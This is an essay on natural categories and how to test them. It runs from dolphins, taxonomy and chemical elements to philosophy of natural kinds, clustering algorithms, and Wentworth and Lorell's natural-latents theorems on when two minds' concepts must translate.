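Each gene still has its own history. A tree that traces a drug-resistance gene through a set of bacteria may differ from one that traces a gene that rarely moves between bacteria. Both trees can be correct, much as Michener's larvae and adults could give two correct classifications by similarity. The choice between them depends on whether a microbiologist wants to follow the resistance or the cells that carry it.

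## Criteria for a category that is not arbitrary

Cladists could be right or wrong about which animals share an ancestor, and this gave them a standard that the numerical school lacked. Chemists cannot classify by descent, because gold atoms do not descend from one another, yet hardly anyone thinks "gold" is an arbitrary category. If both "mammal" and "gold" are good categories, descent is probably one example of a more general criterion.

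### What a dolphin's relatives reveal

Zack Davis's essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* argues that people who group animals by ancestry can predict more about them. Davis is answering the objection that, even though dolphins descend from land mammals, only biologists have a reason to group them that way, since dolphins look and move like trout and live in water too.

Davis starts with the genome. A dolphin's DNA influences its blowhole, its flippers and nearly everything else about its body, so it is a common cause of all these features. Someone who sees a blowhole will expect flippers, because the blowhole suggests a dolphin. But someone who already knows that the animal is a dolphin learns nothing more about its flippers by looking at its blowhole. Knowing the species therefore *screens off* the two features from each other. In general, C screens off X from Y when

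P(X, Y | C) = P(X | C) × P(Y | C)

Suppose a beach has equal numbers of two snail species. In the first, 80 per cent of the snails have dark shells and 80 per cent have thick shells. In the second, both figures are 20 per cent. Colour and thickness vary independently within each species. Half of all the snails have thick shells, but 68 per cent of the dark ones do, because a dark snail probably belongs to the first species. A collector who knows the species can ignore colour when predicting thickness, because in the first species, for example, 80 per cent of both dark and pale snails have thick shells.

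Davis thinks the common-cause account explains more than treating animals as clusters in a space of features, because somebody has to choose the dimensions of that space. A common cause explains why the clusters exist and why they extend to features nobody had considered. Davis admits that the account doesn't explain where the variables in a causal diagram come from.

Nobody first recognised dolphins by counting their bones, for example. Davis could not find the number of bones in a dolphin, but is confident that nearly all members of a given dolphin species have the same number. Complex organs evolve in steps, and each useful mutation has to spread through the species before selection can favour the next one that depends on it. Members of a species therefore share one basic design, so anatomists can say that the human skeleton has 206 bones without examining everybody. Someone who knows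 that an animal is a dolphin can also predict that it has eyelids, nurses its young and sleeps with half its brain at a time.

"Finned swimming animal" is much less informative. Davis grants in an earlier essay, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, that the category lets people predict fins and a streamlined body, since all these animals have to push through water. But 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, and it would be wrong to infer from this that dolphins do too. Living in water affects the features that matter for swimming but does not affect many others.

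The argument works better for "dolphin" than for "mammal", though some features remain correlated even within a species. A well-fed dolphin, for example, may have both a longer tail and longer flippers. Among mammals, an animal with a blowhole is far more likely to have flippers than one without, so knowing that an animal is a mammal doesn't make these features independent. Two lines of descent can instead be independent given their common ancestor. If biologists knew everything about the last common ancestor of cows and dolphins, they would learn nothing more about dolphins by studying cows, unless the two lineages had later faced similar conditions or exchanged genes.

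### Fish, fruit and sprained ankles

Davis defends paraphyletic groups such as fish, although cladists accept only clades. No inherited feature distinguishes all fish from all land vertebrates, but land vertebrates acquired many adaptations to life on land, and Davis thinks it reasonable to want a word for their relatives that did not. "Monkeys" excluding apes and "reptiles" excluding birds are useful for similar reasons.

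Davis's looser requirement is that a good category should form a connected part of the family tree, meaning that you can trace a path between any two members through their ancestors without leaving the category. Fish meet this requirement, so Davis can accept them as a group that excludes dolphins. Adding dolphins would break the connection, because the path from a trout to a dolphin passes through land mammals.

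People noticed some of these groups long before they knew about evolution. Aristotle listed whales and dolphins separately from fish, and the German word for bat, *Fledermaus* ("flutter mouse"), goes back to Old High German. This suggests that the similarities were already observable, though readers of the Bible also took the "great fish" that swallowed Jonah to be a whale.

The sceptic might reply that a category depends on what someone wants to do. A cook choosing fruit for a pizza cares about its taste, not whether its anatomy is like an apple's. Davis answers that people with something at stake usually come to care about causes. A sprain and a stress fracture may hurt in the same way, but a runner needs to know which injury it is because they heal differently. Doctors distinguish bacterial from viral infections because antibiotics work only on bacterial ones.

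The sceptic might also propose to call dolphins fish but still make correct predictions about them. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* responds with the example of two equally large clusters of objects, one centred on the values (1, 2, 3) and the other on (2, 4, 6). Someone who really treats them as one category, and sees an object whose first value is 2, will predict the averages, 3 and 4.5, for the other two values. To predict 4 and 6, they must still distinguish the two clusters, whatever names they use.

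This shows that people can choose which features to study, but not which features go together. Davis accepts that dolphins belong to one cluster on the features swimmers share and to another on the features mammals share. Neither grouping is a mistake in itself. Davis prefers the mammal grouping as the default because mammals share far more features, but this requires a way of counting features, and the numerical school could not agree on one. A better defence is that "mammal" continues to predict the new features zoologists find.

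### Prediction and agreement

That defence amounts to the test that Goodman's remarks suggested, which is to check how well groups predict *unused characters*. One measure of success is the amount by which knowing the group reduces uncertainty about a character:

I(G; X) = H(X) − H(X | G)

Here G is the group, X is the unused character, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. Davis uses this measure to show how employers can make a category less informative. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. The uncertainty about pay is 0.918 bits, and knowing the title removes all of it. If employers then give grand titles to half of the low-paid workers, knowing the title removes only 0.252 bits. Everyone still agrees about who has which title, but job-seekers learn much less about pay from it.

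The result depends on which characters the taxonomist holds back, as with Michener's bees. The test can also favour groups that are too small, because dividing a group never increases the average uncertainty about its known members. Testing the groups on new organisms helps, since a group with only one member has no others to predict.

Taxonomists can also test for congruence, which is whether independent sets of characters produce the same groups. There are 35 ways to divide eight animals into two groups of four. If the groupings based on teeth and on blood proteins were unrelated, and every division were equally likely, the two would match once in 35 times. With a third unrelated set of characters, all three groupings would match once in 1,225 times.

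Such agreement is hard to explain by the taxonomist's preferences, especially if one person records the teeth and another the proteins. But the calculation is invalid if the sets are not independent, as with several segments of one leg. Independent features can also agree for a reason other than descent. Dolphins resemble seals in body shape, limb shape and their thick layer of fat because life in cold water favours all three. Disagreement does not show that a group is unreal either, because the larvae and adults of one lineage can evolve at very different rates.

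### The shortest description

Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed a different test, in which the best classification is the one that lets somebody record all the measurements of the things being classified in the shortest message. They were dissatisfied with the many measures of similarity then available, which gave significantly different classifications and left users to pick whichever seemed most useful.

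The sender of the message could simply list every measurement. If the objects form classes, it may be shorter to describe each class once, then name each object's class and say how the object differs from the class average. Common classes get short names, so naming a class that contains a proportion *p* of the objects costs −ln *p*. If a measurement *x* comes from a class with mean μ and standard deviation σ, recording it to the nearest ε costs about

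ln(σ√(2π) / ε) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

Measurements can be recorded in a shorter message when the members of a class are alike. But each extra class needs its own description, so dividing the objects further eventually makes the message longer. The best number of classes is the one that gives the shortest message, so nobody has to decide where to draw a line across a tree diagram. With more specimens, the length of the class descriptions matters less, and the method can separate classes that differ only slightly.

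Wallace and Boulton tested their program SNOB on about 30 measurements of 217 fur seal skulls, which zoologists had assigned to six species. The program had no information about sex or place of capture. It found seven classes, one of which contained 59 of the 60 males of one species and two other males. Another contained 17 of the 18 females of that species and one other female. SNOB could not separate two of the species, whose skulls were also hard to tell apart by eye. In a third species, it grouped about half of the males, the younger ones, with the females.

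Wallace and Boulton reported that SNOB's classes agreed well with conventional taxonomy. But SNOB had put the males and females of one seal species in separate classes, and no taxonomist would treat them as two taxa. Sex has a large effect on a fur seal's skull, so the groups SNOB found were real, although they were not lineages.

Rescaling an attribute doesn't change this measure. Changing from centimetres to millimetres multiplies *x*, μ, σ and ε by ten, which cancels out. The length of each class's description also stays the same, because Wallace and Boulton set the possible range of the class's mean and standard deviation by the spread of the whole sample. Measuring more finely makes ε smaller, which lengthens the message by the same amount for every classification.

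Replacing attributes with combinations of them can change the classes the program finds, because it treats attributes as uncorrelated within a class. Suppose that, in a single beetle species, body length and leg length have equal spreads and rise together almost perfectly. Dividing the beetles into a large half and a small half reduces the standard deviation of each measurement by about 40 per cent. This shortens the description by 0.51 units per measurement, or 1.01 per beetle, while recording which half a beetle belongs to adds only 0.69. With enough beetles, the total saving exceeds the length needed to describe another class, and the program should split the species in two. If the data instead contain the sum and the difference of the two lengths, the difference barely varies, so the division saves only 0.51 units per beetle. That is less than the 0.69 it adds, so the program would leave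 the species whole.

Wallace and Boulton hoped to extend the measure to allow for correlations, which would remove this problem for linear changes. Nonlinear changes would still be a problem, because diameters that follow a normal distribution correspond to areas that don't. The shortest description therefore depends on the language used to describe classes. Wallace and Boulton saw this as an advantage, because they thought biologists could use evolutionary theory to investigate how the members of a class should vary, whereas it was much less clear how to investigate the right measure of similarity.

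### Redescription and common causes

*Invariance under redescription* means that a category does not depend on the choice of coordinates. This requirement is precise only if taxonomists say which changes of description they mean. SNOB meets it for changes of unit but can fail when the variables are replaced by mixtures of them.

No useful method can produce the same groups under every recoding that preserves information. Such a recoding could swap the descriptions of any two different animals, so a method unaffected by all of them could use only whether descriptions were identical. This leads to the same difficulty as the ugly duckling theorem, that no two different animals are more alike than any other two. A method that puts every animal in one group is unaffected by any recoding, but it is useless. We therefore have good reason to reject a grouping that changes between metres and centimetres,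 but invariance can't show that a grouping is natural.

*Having a common cause* is a stronger requirement. The members of a category should have the same cause, or the same kind of cause, that produces many of their features and screens those features off from one another. This explains why people can use the category to predict features they have not measured. They have no reason to expect good predictions about features that the cause doesn't affect.

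Screening off alone is too weak a criterion. A complete list of an animal's features screens them all off from one another, because it leaves nothing to predict. The cause therefore has to be much simpler than the features it explains. It also has to affect enough of them to be worth knowing about. Everything rescued from a burning house may smell of smoke because of the fire, but someone who knows that a chair was in the house can predict little else about the chair. Finally, most things have several causes, and a biologist studying a seal's skull has to decide whether to investigate the effect of species, sex, age or diet.

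### Trees and chemical elements

Trees and chemical elements show how far these tests work without a shared lineage.

| Criterion | Dolphins as mammals | Trees | Chemical elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused characters | Predicts features throughout the body | Predicts some, such as a long life | Predicts most chemical behaviour |
| Independent characters | Anatomy and DNA agree | Growth form and flowers often disagree | Reactions and emitted light agree |
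| Shortest description | Saves a great deal | Saves some, mainly on growth and ecology | Saves a great deal |
| Redescription | Ancestry stays the same, though estimates of it can change | Depends on the minimum height and what counts as a trunk | The number of protons stays the same |
| Common cause | Genes inherited from one ancestor | Competition for light in many lineages | The electric charge of the nucleus |

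An oak is more closely related to a strawberry than to a pine, and a palm is more closely related to grass than to an oak. Plants have evolved into trees many times. Davis mentions trees as a case where people might reasonably want a word for similarities caused by convergence.

Knowing that a plant is a tree lets people predict things about it that aren't in the definition of "tree". Tall plants get more light, but they need stiff stems, a way of lifting water and usually many years to recover the energy used to grow a trunk. A forester can therefore use the category to predict shade and vulnerability to storms. But a chemist looking for another plant that makes the same drug as a particular tree would do better to search among the tree's relatives, even if they are small herbs.

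Competition for light is a weaker kind of common cause than descent. All mammals came from one ancestor, but trees arose because the same kind of pressure acted repeatedly on different plants, and it affected only some of their features.

The elements also have causes that act separately in each atom, but they support much better predictions. Every gold atom has 79 protons. Their charge determines the number and arrangement of electrons in a neutral atom, which determines nearly all of its chemistry. Two gold atoms that formed billions of years apart react in the same way. Once a chemist knows how many protons an atom has, finding out how it reacts with chlorine hardly helps predict how it will react with oxygen.

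Descent isn't necessary for a category to be natural. A dolphin's calf resembles its mother in thousands of details only because organisms copy their genes. Atoms of the same element are alike without any copying, because physical laws produce the same result each time.

Chemists' interests still had some influence on how they defined the elements. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, discusses the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that early chemists might have used atomic weight as well as atomic number if they had cared more about the speed of reactions. Deuterium, for example, has one proton, like ordinary hydrogen, but its atoms weigh twice as much and their bonds often break several times more slowly. These chemists would have divided our elements more finely, but would still have needed to count protons. Scientists who cared only about how materials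 behave in centrifuges might have classified them by density, which would cut across the elements.

### Mechanisms, individuals and many kinds

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds covers both mammals and trees fairly well. On this view, a kind is often a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. No single property is essential, so a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. Interbreeding and shared ways of developing help keep the properties of a species together, and competition for light works in a similar way for trees.

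Members of a species can nevertheless differ greatly, as caterpillars and butterflies do. To account for this, *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* uses information theory to redefine what it means for properties to occur together. In *Homeostasis, Higher Taxa, and Monophyly*, Boyd notes that the cluster of properties that defines a higher taxon, a group larger than a species, doesn't always appear when a new species branches off. The cluster and the clade may therefore have different boundaries, so Boyd recommends a different definition of monophyly.

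Boyd thought that kinds depend partly on human interests. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) quote his view that they are features of the ways in which human practice "engages with the rest of the world", but object that his theory neglects many of the kinds that scientists use. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) sets two broader conditions. A classification should do the job people introduced it for, and its success should depend on the world rather than only on what people think. A museum's catalogue numbers meet the first condition because they help people find specimens, but they fail the second because they work only if curators have decided where to put the specimens.

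Other philosophers think that taxa are not kinds. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual thing, like a business firm. A species then has a proper name and no defining properties, and organisms are its parts rather than its members. David Hull later developed this view. On this view, if animals exactly like dolphins evolved on another planet, they would not be dolphins, because they would belong to a different lineage, whereas an atom with 79 protons there would still be gold.

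According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, most biologists and philosophers prefer to regard species as individuals. If they are right, descent shows where one historical thing ends and another begins, but it is not a general test for categories. A chemist classifying atoms must instead decide which separate things are alike. Davis's argument still explains why the parts of a lineage are usually alike.

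The philosopher John Dupré and other pluralists hold that there are several equally good ways to group the same things. Ecologists divide animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists divide them into lineages. Pluralists can still reject a category such as "animals born on a Tuesday" because it serves no known science. Brigandt argues in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’* that philosophers should study each kind together with the aims that lead people to use it, including environmental, ethical and political ones.

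### Categories that serve many inquirers

Laura Franklin-Hall agrees that aims matter but doesn't want natural kinds to depend on whatever people happen to want. If people's only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, a simple pragmatist would have to call those four objects a natural kind. But Franklin-Hall also sees a problem for realists, who think that natural kinds don't depend on people. Scientists' interests influence their categories, so realists need to explain why those categories match the natural kinds without assuming that scientists were lucky to have the right interests.

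Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and most possible inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours well. Franklin-Hall calls these categories bottlenecks because inquirers with many different purposes would arrive at them.

Such agreement is possible partly because features come in clusters. One zoologist may care about milk and another about ear bones, but both will find "mammal" useful. Some categories are also useful in many different systems. Neurons, for example, help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so people studying either animal have a reason to distinguish neurons from other cells.

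This agreement has limits. Some immune-system features vary widely within a species, and tooth wear can depend more on where an animal lives than on its species. Scientists who studied only these features might do better with other categories. Franklin-Hall's account allows for this, since a category only has to serve most neighbouring inquirers.

The account explains the tests based on prediction well, because a category that predicts many features will serve people with many different interests. Its weak point is the choice of neighbouring inquirers, since Franklin-Hall accepts that people themselves determine which ones count as close enough. An inquirer with very different aims or abilities might not use the same categories.

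### Can a clustering program find natural kinds?

The statistician Christian Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that there is no single true clustering for a program to find. Researchers can have several aims, which may conflict. They may want the members of a cluster to be close together, the clusters to have gaps between them, or the features within each cluster to be nearly independent. They may also want the clusters to match variables that the program did not use.

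Suppose a data set contains a small ball of points surrounded by a wide, empty space and then a ring of points. Someone who separates clusters by looking for gaps will treat the ring as one cluster, even though points on opposite sides of it are further apart than any other points in the data. This might suit a biologist studying a species whose members vary gradually across a large area, but it would be a bad choice for an image library that shows one typical picture from each cluster, because many pictures in the ring would look nothing like the one chosen to represent them.

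In Christian Hennig's view, researchers can look for real groups, but they have to say what would make a group real and be prepared to find none in the data.

The philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg debated a similar point in 2023. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) summarises the exchange. Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, or something very like them. Sterkenburg objected that somebody first has to give the algorithm a measure of distance, and that this choice, more than the algorithm, determines how things are grouped.

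Sterkenburg also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, citing a theorem that Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. Kleinberg proved that no clustering rule can meet three reasonable requirements at once. The rule should ignore changes of scale, be able to produce any grouping, and keep the same groups if their members move closer together and the groups move further apart.

In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) responded that the choice of distance measure and the later checks are part of the algorithm. Researchers can also test whether clusters are stable and whether they generalise to new data. Watson restated the claim that clustering, or something very like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds.

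Mollema thinks Sterkenburg demanded too much, because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate a natural kind. But Mollema also thinks Watson described human categories as tidier than they are. People did not come to use the word "water" by mentally clustering samples of H₂O, and they still use it for liquids that contain many other substances.

Sterkenburg seems right about the algorithm on its own, since changing the units was enough to alter a numerical taxonomist's groups. Watson has a better case if clustering includes choosing measurements and checking the results, but then much of the credit belongs to the people who do that work. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment on the debate, suggests that algorithms only construct clusters, which someone else has to identify with natural kinds. It quotes Watson's example of checking whether patients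 in different disease subtypes differ in how long they survive. If a program grouped patients only by gene activity, and one group then lived twice as long as another, doctors would have good evidence that the groups reflected something about the disease.

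## When two minds' concepts are guaranteed to translate

Franklin-Hall expected inquirers with different aims to arrive at many of the same categories, but did not prove that they would. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves something close to this for two agents who make the same predictions. If one agent's concept meets two conditions, the other agent must have enough information to work out that concept, whatever concepts it uses itself.

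The underlying difficulty, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that two theories can agree on every prediction and still have quite different contents. On the beach with two snail species, one species is mostly dark and thick-shelled, and the other is mostly pale and thin-shelled. One collector explains the link between colour and thickness by saying there are two species. Another has never heard of species but remembers how often dark snails and pale ones have thick shells. The two collectors give the same probability to every combination of colour and thickness. But nobody can work out the first collector's "species" from the second's "colour", because a fifth of the dark snails belong to the mostly pale species.

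### Two conditions

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each observable can be a single measurement or a long list of them. Alice and Bob may use different latent variables to explain how the observables are connected, and Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable will determine hers.

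The first condition is *mediation*, which means that the observables are independent of each other given the latent variable, M. Both agents' latents have to meet this condition, because a latent that doesn't would leave some of the dependence between the observables unexplained.

The second condition is *redundancy*, which means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent variable. R is redundant if there are two functions for which

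R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals its colour.

The snails' species mediates between colour and thickness, but it isn't redundant, because neither feature identifies the species for certain. Suppose the collector instead records 100 features that behave like colour and puts 50 in each observable. Going by the majority of the features in either observable, the collector would misidentify fewer than one snail in 10,000, so species is almost redundant. Taxonomists were looking for much the same thing when they checked whether independent sets of characters gave the same groups.

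Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The observables are the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated portions of the gas. A physicist can estimate the temperature very precisely from either portion. Once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one portion gives almost no further information about those in the other, because many collisions have scrambled any other information the portions shared.

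### Why Bob can't avoid Alice's concept

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R. If R could still take two different values, learning f₁(X₁) would reveal f₂(X₂), and they would not be independent. So R has only one possible value for each value of M.

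This gives Alice her guarantee. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, just as the second collector used colour. Once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ is a mediator. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

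Translation is generally guaranteed in only one direction. Suppose Alice tracks the temperature of a gas, while Bob tracks both the temperature and the colour of the container. Bob can derive everything Alice tracks from what he knows, but she can't do the same because the temperature doesn't determine the colour. If both latents are natural, however, each determines the other, so they carry exactly the same information.

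A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, and it is the smallest mediator because every other mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds with limited capacity will often come to use natural latents for these reasons, although they don't prove it.

Mediation alone is too easy to satisfy. *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018), a paper on finding hidden variables, makes this point and searches for a mediator with as little entropy as possible, which rules out needlessly complicated explanations. But unless Alice's simplest mediator is also redundant, it might still not be a function of Bob's.

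### Two thousand coin flips

Few concepts meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors. Measured in bits,

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains for somebody who knows M. The first term on the right is the part of the connection that M fails to explain. Each of the other two terms is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one observable.

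In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the coin's bias and initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias is the mediator M. R is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the first error is zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first. After seeing only the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. Allowing the same error for each batch, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

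That bound is higher than it needs to be. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound can be cut to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time will give about 900 heads in each batch, but the median records only that there were more heads than tails. The coin's bias, rounded to a sensible precision, comes much closer to being a natural latent. For a similar problem with 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500, because treating every roll as a separate observable would give a much poorer bound.

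### Connections without a natural latent

Two observables can be closely connected and still have no natural latent. Suppose two birdwatchers each report whether a distant bird is a duck. Each says "duck" half the time, and they agree 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations of reports are possible, so only a constant could be determined for certain from either report alone, and a constant can't explain why the birdwatchers usually agree. If Alice uses the first report as her latent and Bob uses the second, each has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's latent, out of a possible 1 bit.

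An exact natural latent exists only when each observable alone reveals the same fact and the two are independent once that fact is known. Some concepts fail this test because they depend on how the parts are arranged. If a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch alone may reveal anything about the lamp. A single atom from a dolphin doesn't reveal what animal it came from, but a piece of skin does, because its cells contain DNA. Whether "dolphin" is redundant, meaning that each piece reveals it, therefore depends on the size of the pieces.

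### Units drop out, but the choice of parts remains

Numerical taxonomists needed a measure of distance between organisms before they could form clusters, so they had to decide how many grams of body mass were equivalent to a millimetre of wing. Wentworth avoids that decision by explaining clusters through independence. If the measurements in a cluster follow a normal distribution, somebody who knows the cluster's average and spread learns nothing more about one member by looking at another.

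A probability distribution now replaces the distance. Alice and Bob start with one, but a taxonomist with a table of 98 bees has to estimate it, which requires assumptions about its form. Wallace and Boulton, for example, assumed that attributes were uncorrelated within a class.

Given the distribution, the choice of units makes no difference. Suppose Alice replaces X₁ with g(X₁), where g is any change she can undo. Anyone who knows g(X₁) also knows X₁, so the observables are still independent given the latent, and Alice can still recover the latent by undoing g and then applying f₁. She can change metres to centimetres. She can also change the diameters of fossils to areas, even though this could alter groups based on Mahalanobis distance. She can even replace a mouse's body length with its total length, as long as body and tail length belong to the same observable.

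Recodings that mix the two observables are different. Let *s*, *a* and *b* be the results of three independent fair coin tosses, and suppose that four instruments record *s*, *a*, *s* again and *b*. The readings can be divided between two observables in several ways:

| First observable | Second observable | Which observables reveal *s*? | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *a* | *s*, *b* | Both | *s* |
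| *s*, *s* | *a*, *b* | Only the first | Only a constant |

The readings are the same in both rows. In the first, *s* is redundant, and *a* and *b* are independent once *s* is known, so *s* is a natural latent. In the second, the observables have nothing in common, so there is nothing to explain.

Choosing how to divide features into observables therefore raises the same kind of problem the numerical school faced in choosing characters. Suppose a taxonomist puts the larval features of Michener's bees in one observable and the adult features in the other. A natural latent then has to be detectable at both stages, which excludes anything that affects only larvae. If the taxonomist instead puts the head features in one observable and the abdominal features in the other, something that affects only larvae could qualify, provided it shapes both the head and the abdomen.

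Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the observables. The two researchers usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. Wentworth expects the local structure of physics to strongly favor one division, because causes and senses don't usually mix the states of distant places.

This works well for a gas, but physicists don't always describe things place by place. Suppose two particles are either both near the left end of a tube or both near the right end, each jiggling slightly. You can tell which end they are at from the position of either particle. A physicist might instead record their centre of mass and the distance between them, and you can't tell the end from that distance. Both descriptions are standard, so locality seems a reasonable default but not a complete answer.

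### What Alice and Bob must already share

Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions about the observables. An AI system that predicts much better than people doesn't meet this condition in general, though it may meet it for particular pairs of observables.

Agreement about one pair of observations can be enough to carry a concept into a new theory. Before anyone knew about atomic nuclei, chemists could identify an element from the way one piece of a sample reacted or from the light that another piece gave off. If their predictions about the two pieces were right, and the element fully explained the connection between them, then any later theory that explained the same connection would have to contain enough information to work out the element. This would help explain why "carbon" survived the discovery of the nucleus. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use natural latents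 to check which of their concepts will survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

Even a guaranteed translation can be impractical to compute. Bob might store the temperature in a scrambled form that is easy to produce but extremely hard to reverse. His latent would determine Alice's, but she might never manage to calculate hers from his. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) raises a broader problem with information theory, which can specify what a representation preserves but largely leaves out how its concepts are organised and combined.

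The main open problems in Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) include representation and finding the laws that connect high-level variables. For example, natural latents might pick out the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without providing the equation that relates them.

### Does temperature belong to the gas?

Wentworth also makes the philosophical claim, which goes beyond the theorems, that the best summary of a gas is a property of the gas and doesn't depend on who is studying it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* supports this with the example of molecules bouncing around in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even with excellent initial measurements, a superintelligence or an alien with a completely different kind of mind would soon be able to predict the gas no better than somebody who knew only its energy, volume and number of molecules.

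In a February 2026 reply, a critic accepted the mathematics but disputed this claim. Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by grouping its possible states into cells, and the critic pointed out that the molecules don't determine the grouping. Observers with other instruments or interests might group the states differently. The critic also argued that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which often don't fit together smoothly, so an observer's scale influences which summaries it finds.

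The argument about cells seems weaker than the one about scale. If the cells are all the same size and the number of molecules is fixed, changing that size only adds a constant to the entropy, and the constant disappears when a physicist calculates the temperature. Scale matters more. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so tracking individual molecules would work better for predicting the next trillionth of a second. A prediction for the next century would have to allow for leaks in the box. Wentworth's claim is convincing for the long stretch of time between these extremes.

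Within that stretch, unusual interests alone don't let an observer do without temperature. Someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour can't predict it any better than the standard summary allows. Wentworth has accepted that an observer's senses affect which summaries it can form, but he expects capable minds to overcome the limits of their senses by building instruments, as people did with thermal cameras. That is plausible for temperature, but for any system, somebody still has to specify the observables, how precisely to measure them and how far apart they are before physics can determine the best summary.

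### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but people describe the world with many concepts that apply to different parts of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers this more general case. Demski's (2025) review of the theory, *Condensation*, compares it to organising the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitors ask.

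Suppose the first question asks for *s* and *a*, and the second asks for *s* and *b*. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch:

| Arrangement | First question | Second question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One notebook each for *s*, *a* and *b* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

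Only the third arrangement always reaches the minimum, so it is a *perfect condensation*. A file that merely compressed all the answers could be as short as the single notebook, but the clerk would have to read the whole file to answer one question.

*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of a theorem about condensation. The theorem applies to bundles, each made up of one notebook in a perfect condensation and every other notebook that has all of its tags and more. Each bundle contains enough information to work out the matching bundle in any other perfect condensation of the same questions. A natural latent corresponds to one notebook that all the questions share.

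In Gillen and Chiang's main example, 36 points fall into four clusters, which form two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does well on questions about the whole sequence but badly on questions about a late point alone. A model with separate latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' shared shape does well on most questions. It resembles a classification of genera within families.

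Condensation still depends on how the parts are chosen. If the answers to the questions are (*s*, *s*) and (*a*, *b*) instead, *s* helps to answer only one of them and there is nothing to share. Demski explains that Eisenstat avoids calling the starting variables "observables" partly because anyone who divides observations into variables has already imposed a conceptual frame. Some sets of variables also can't be condensed perfectly, or even close to perfectly, and the theory doesn't account for how much calculation the clerk has to do.

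According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, though they can be encoded in different ways.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat looks for weaker conditions that more systems could meet. In *almost perfect condensation*, an agent can recover a latent from a large enough selection of the variables the latent affects, but not necessarily from each variable alone. If no two latents affect nearly the same variables, two agents' latents should still match one to one. Otherwise, it may take a small set of one agent's latents to determine one of the other's.

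A random walk shows how this can happen. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each to the left or right at random. Alice summarises the walk by recording the walker's position after step 500, then doing the same at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob records the position after different steps, including 480 and 530 but not 500. He can still use those two positions to estimate Alice's record for step 500 with a typical error of about 3.5 steps, compared with about 22 if he knew only where the walk began.

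## The coordinate problem inside neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems describe Alice and Bob by the probabilities they assign. A researcher looking inside a neural network finds lists of numbers instead, and has to decide when two lists are alike. Numerical taxonomists faced much the same decision with their tables of measurements.

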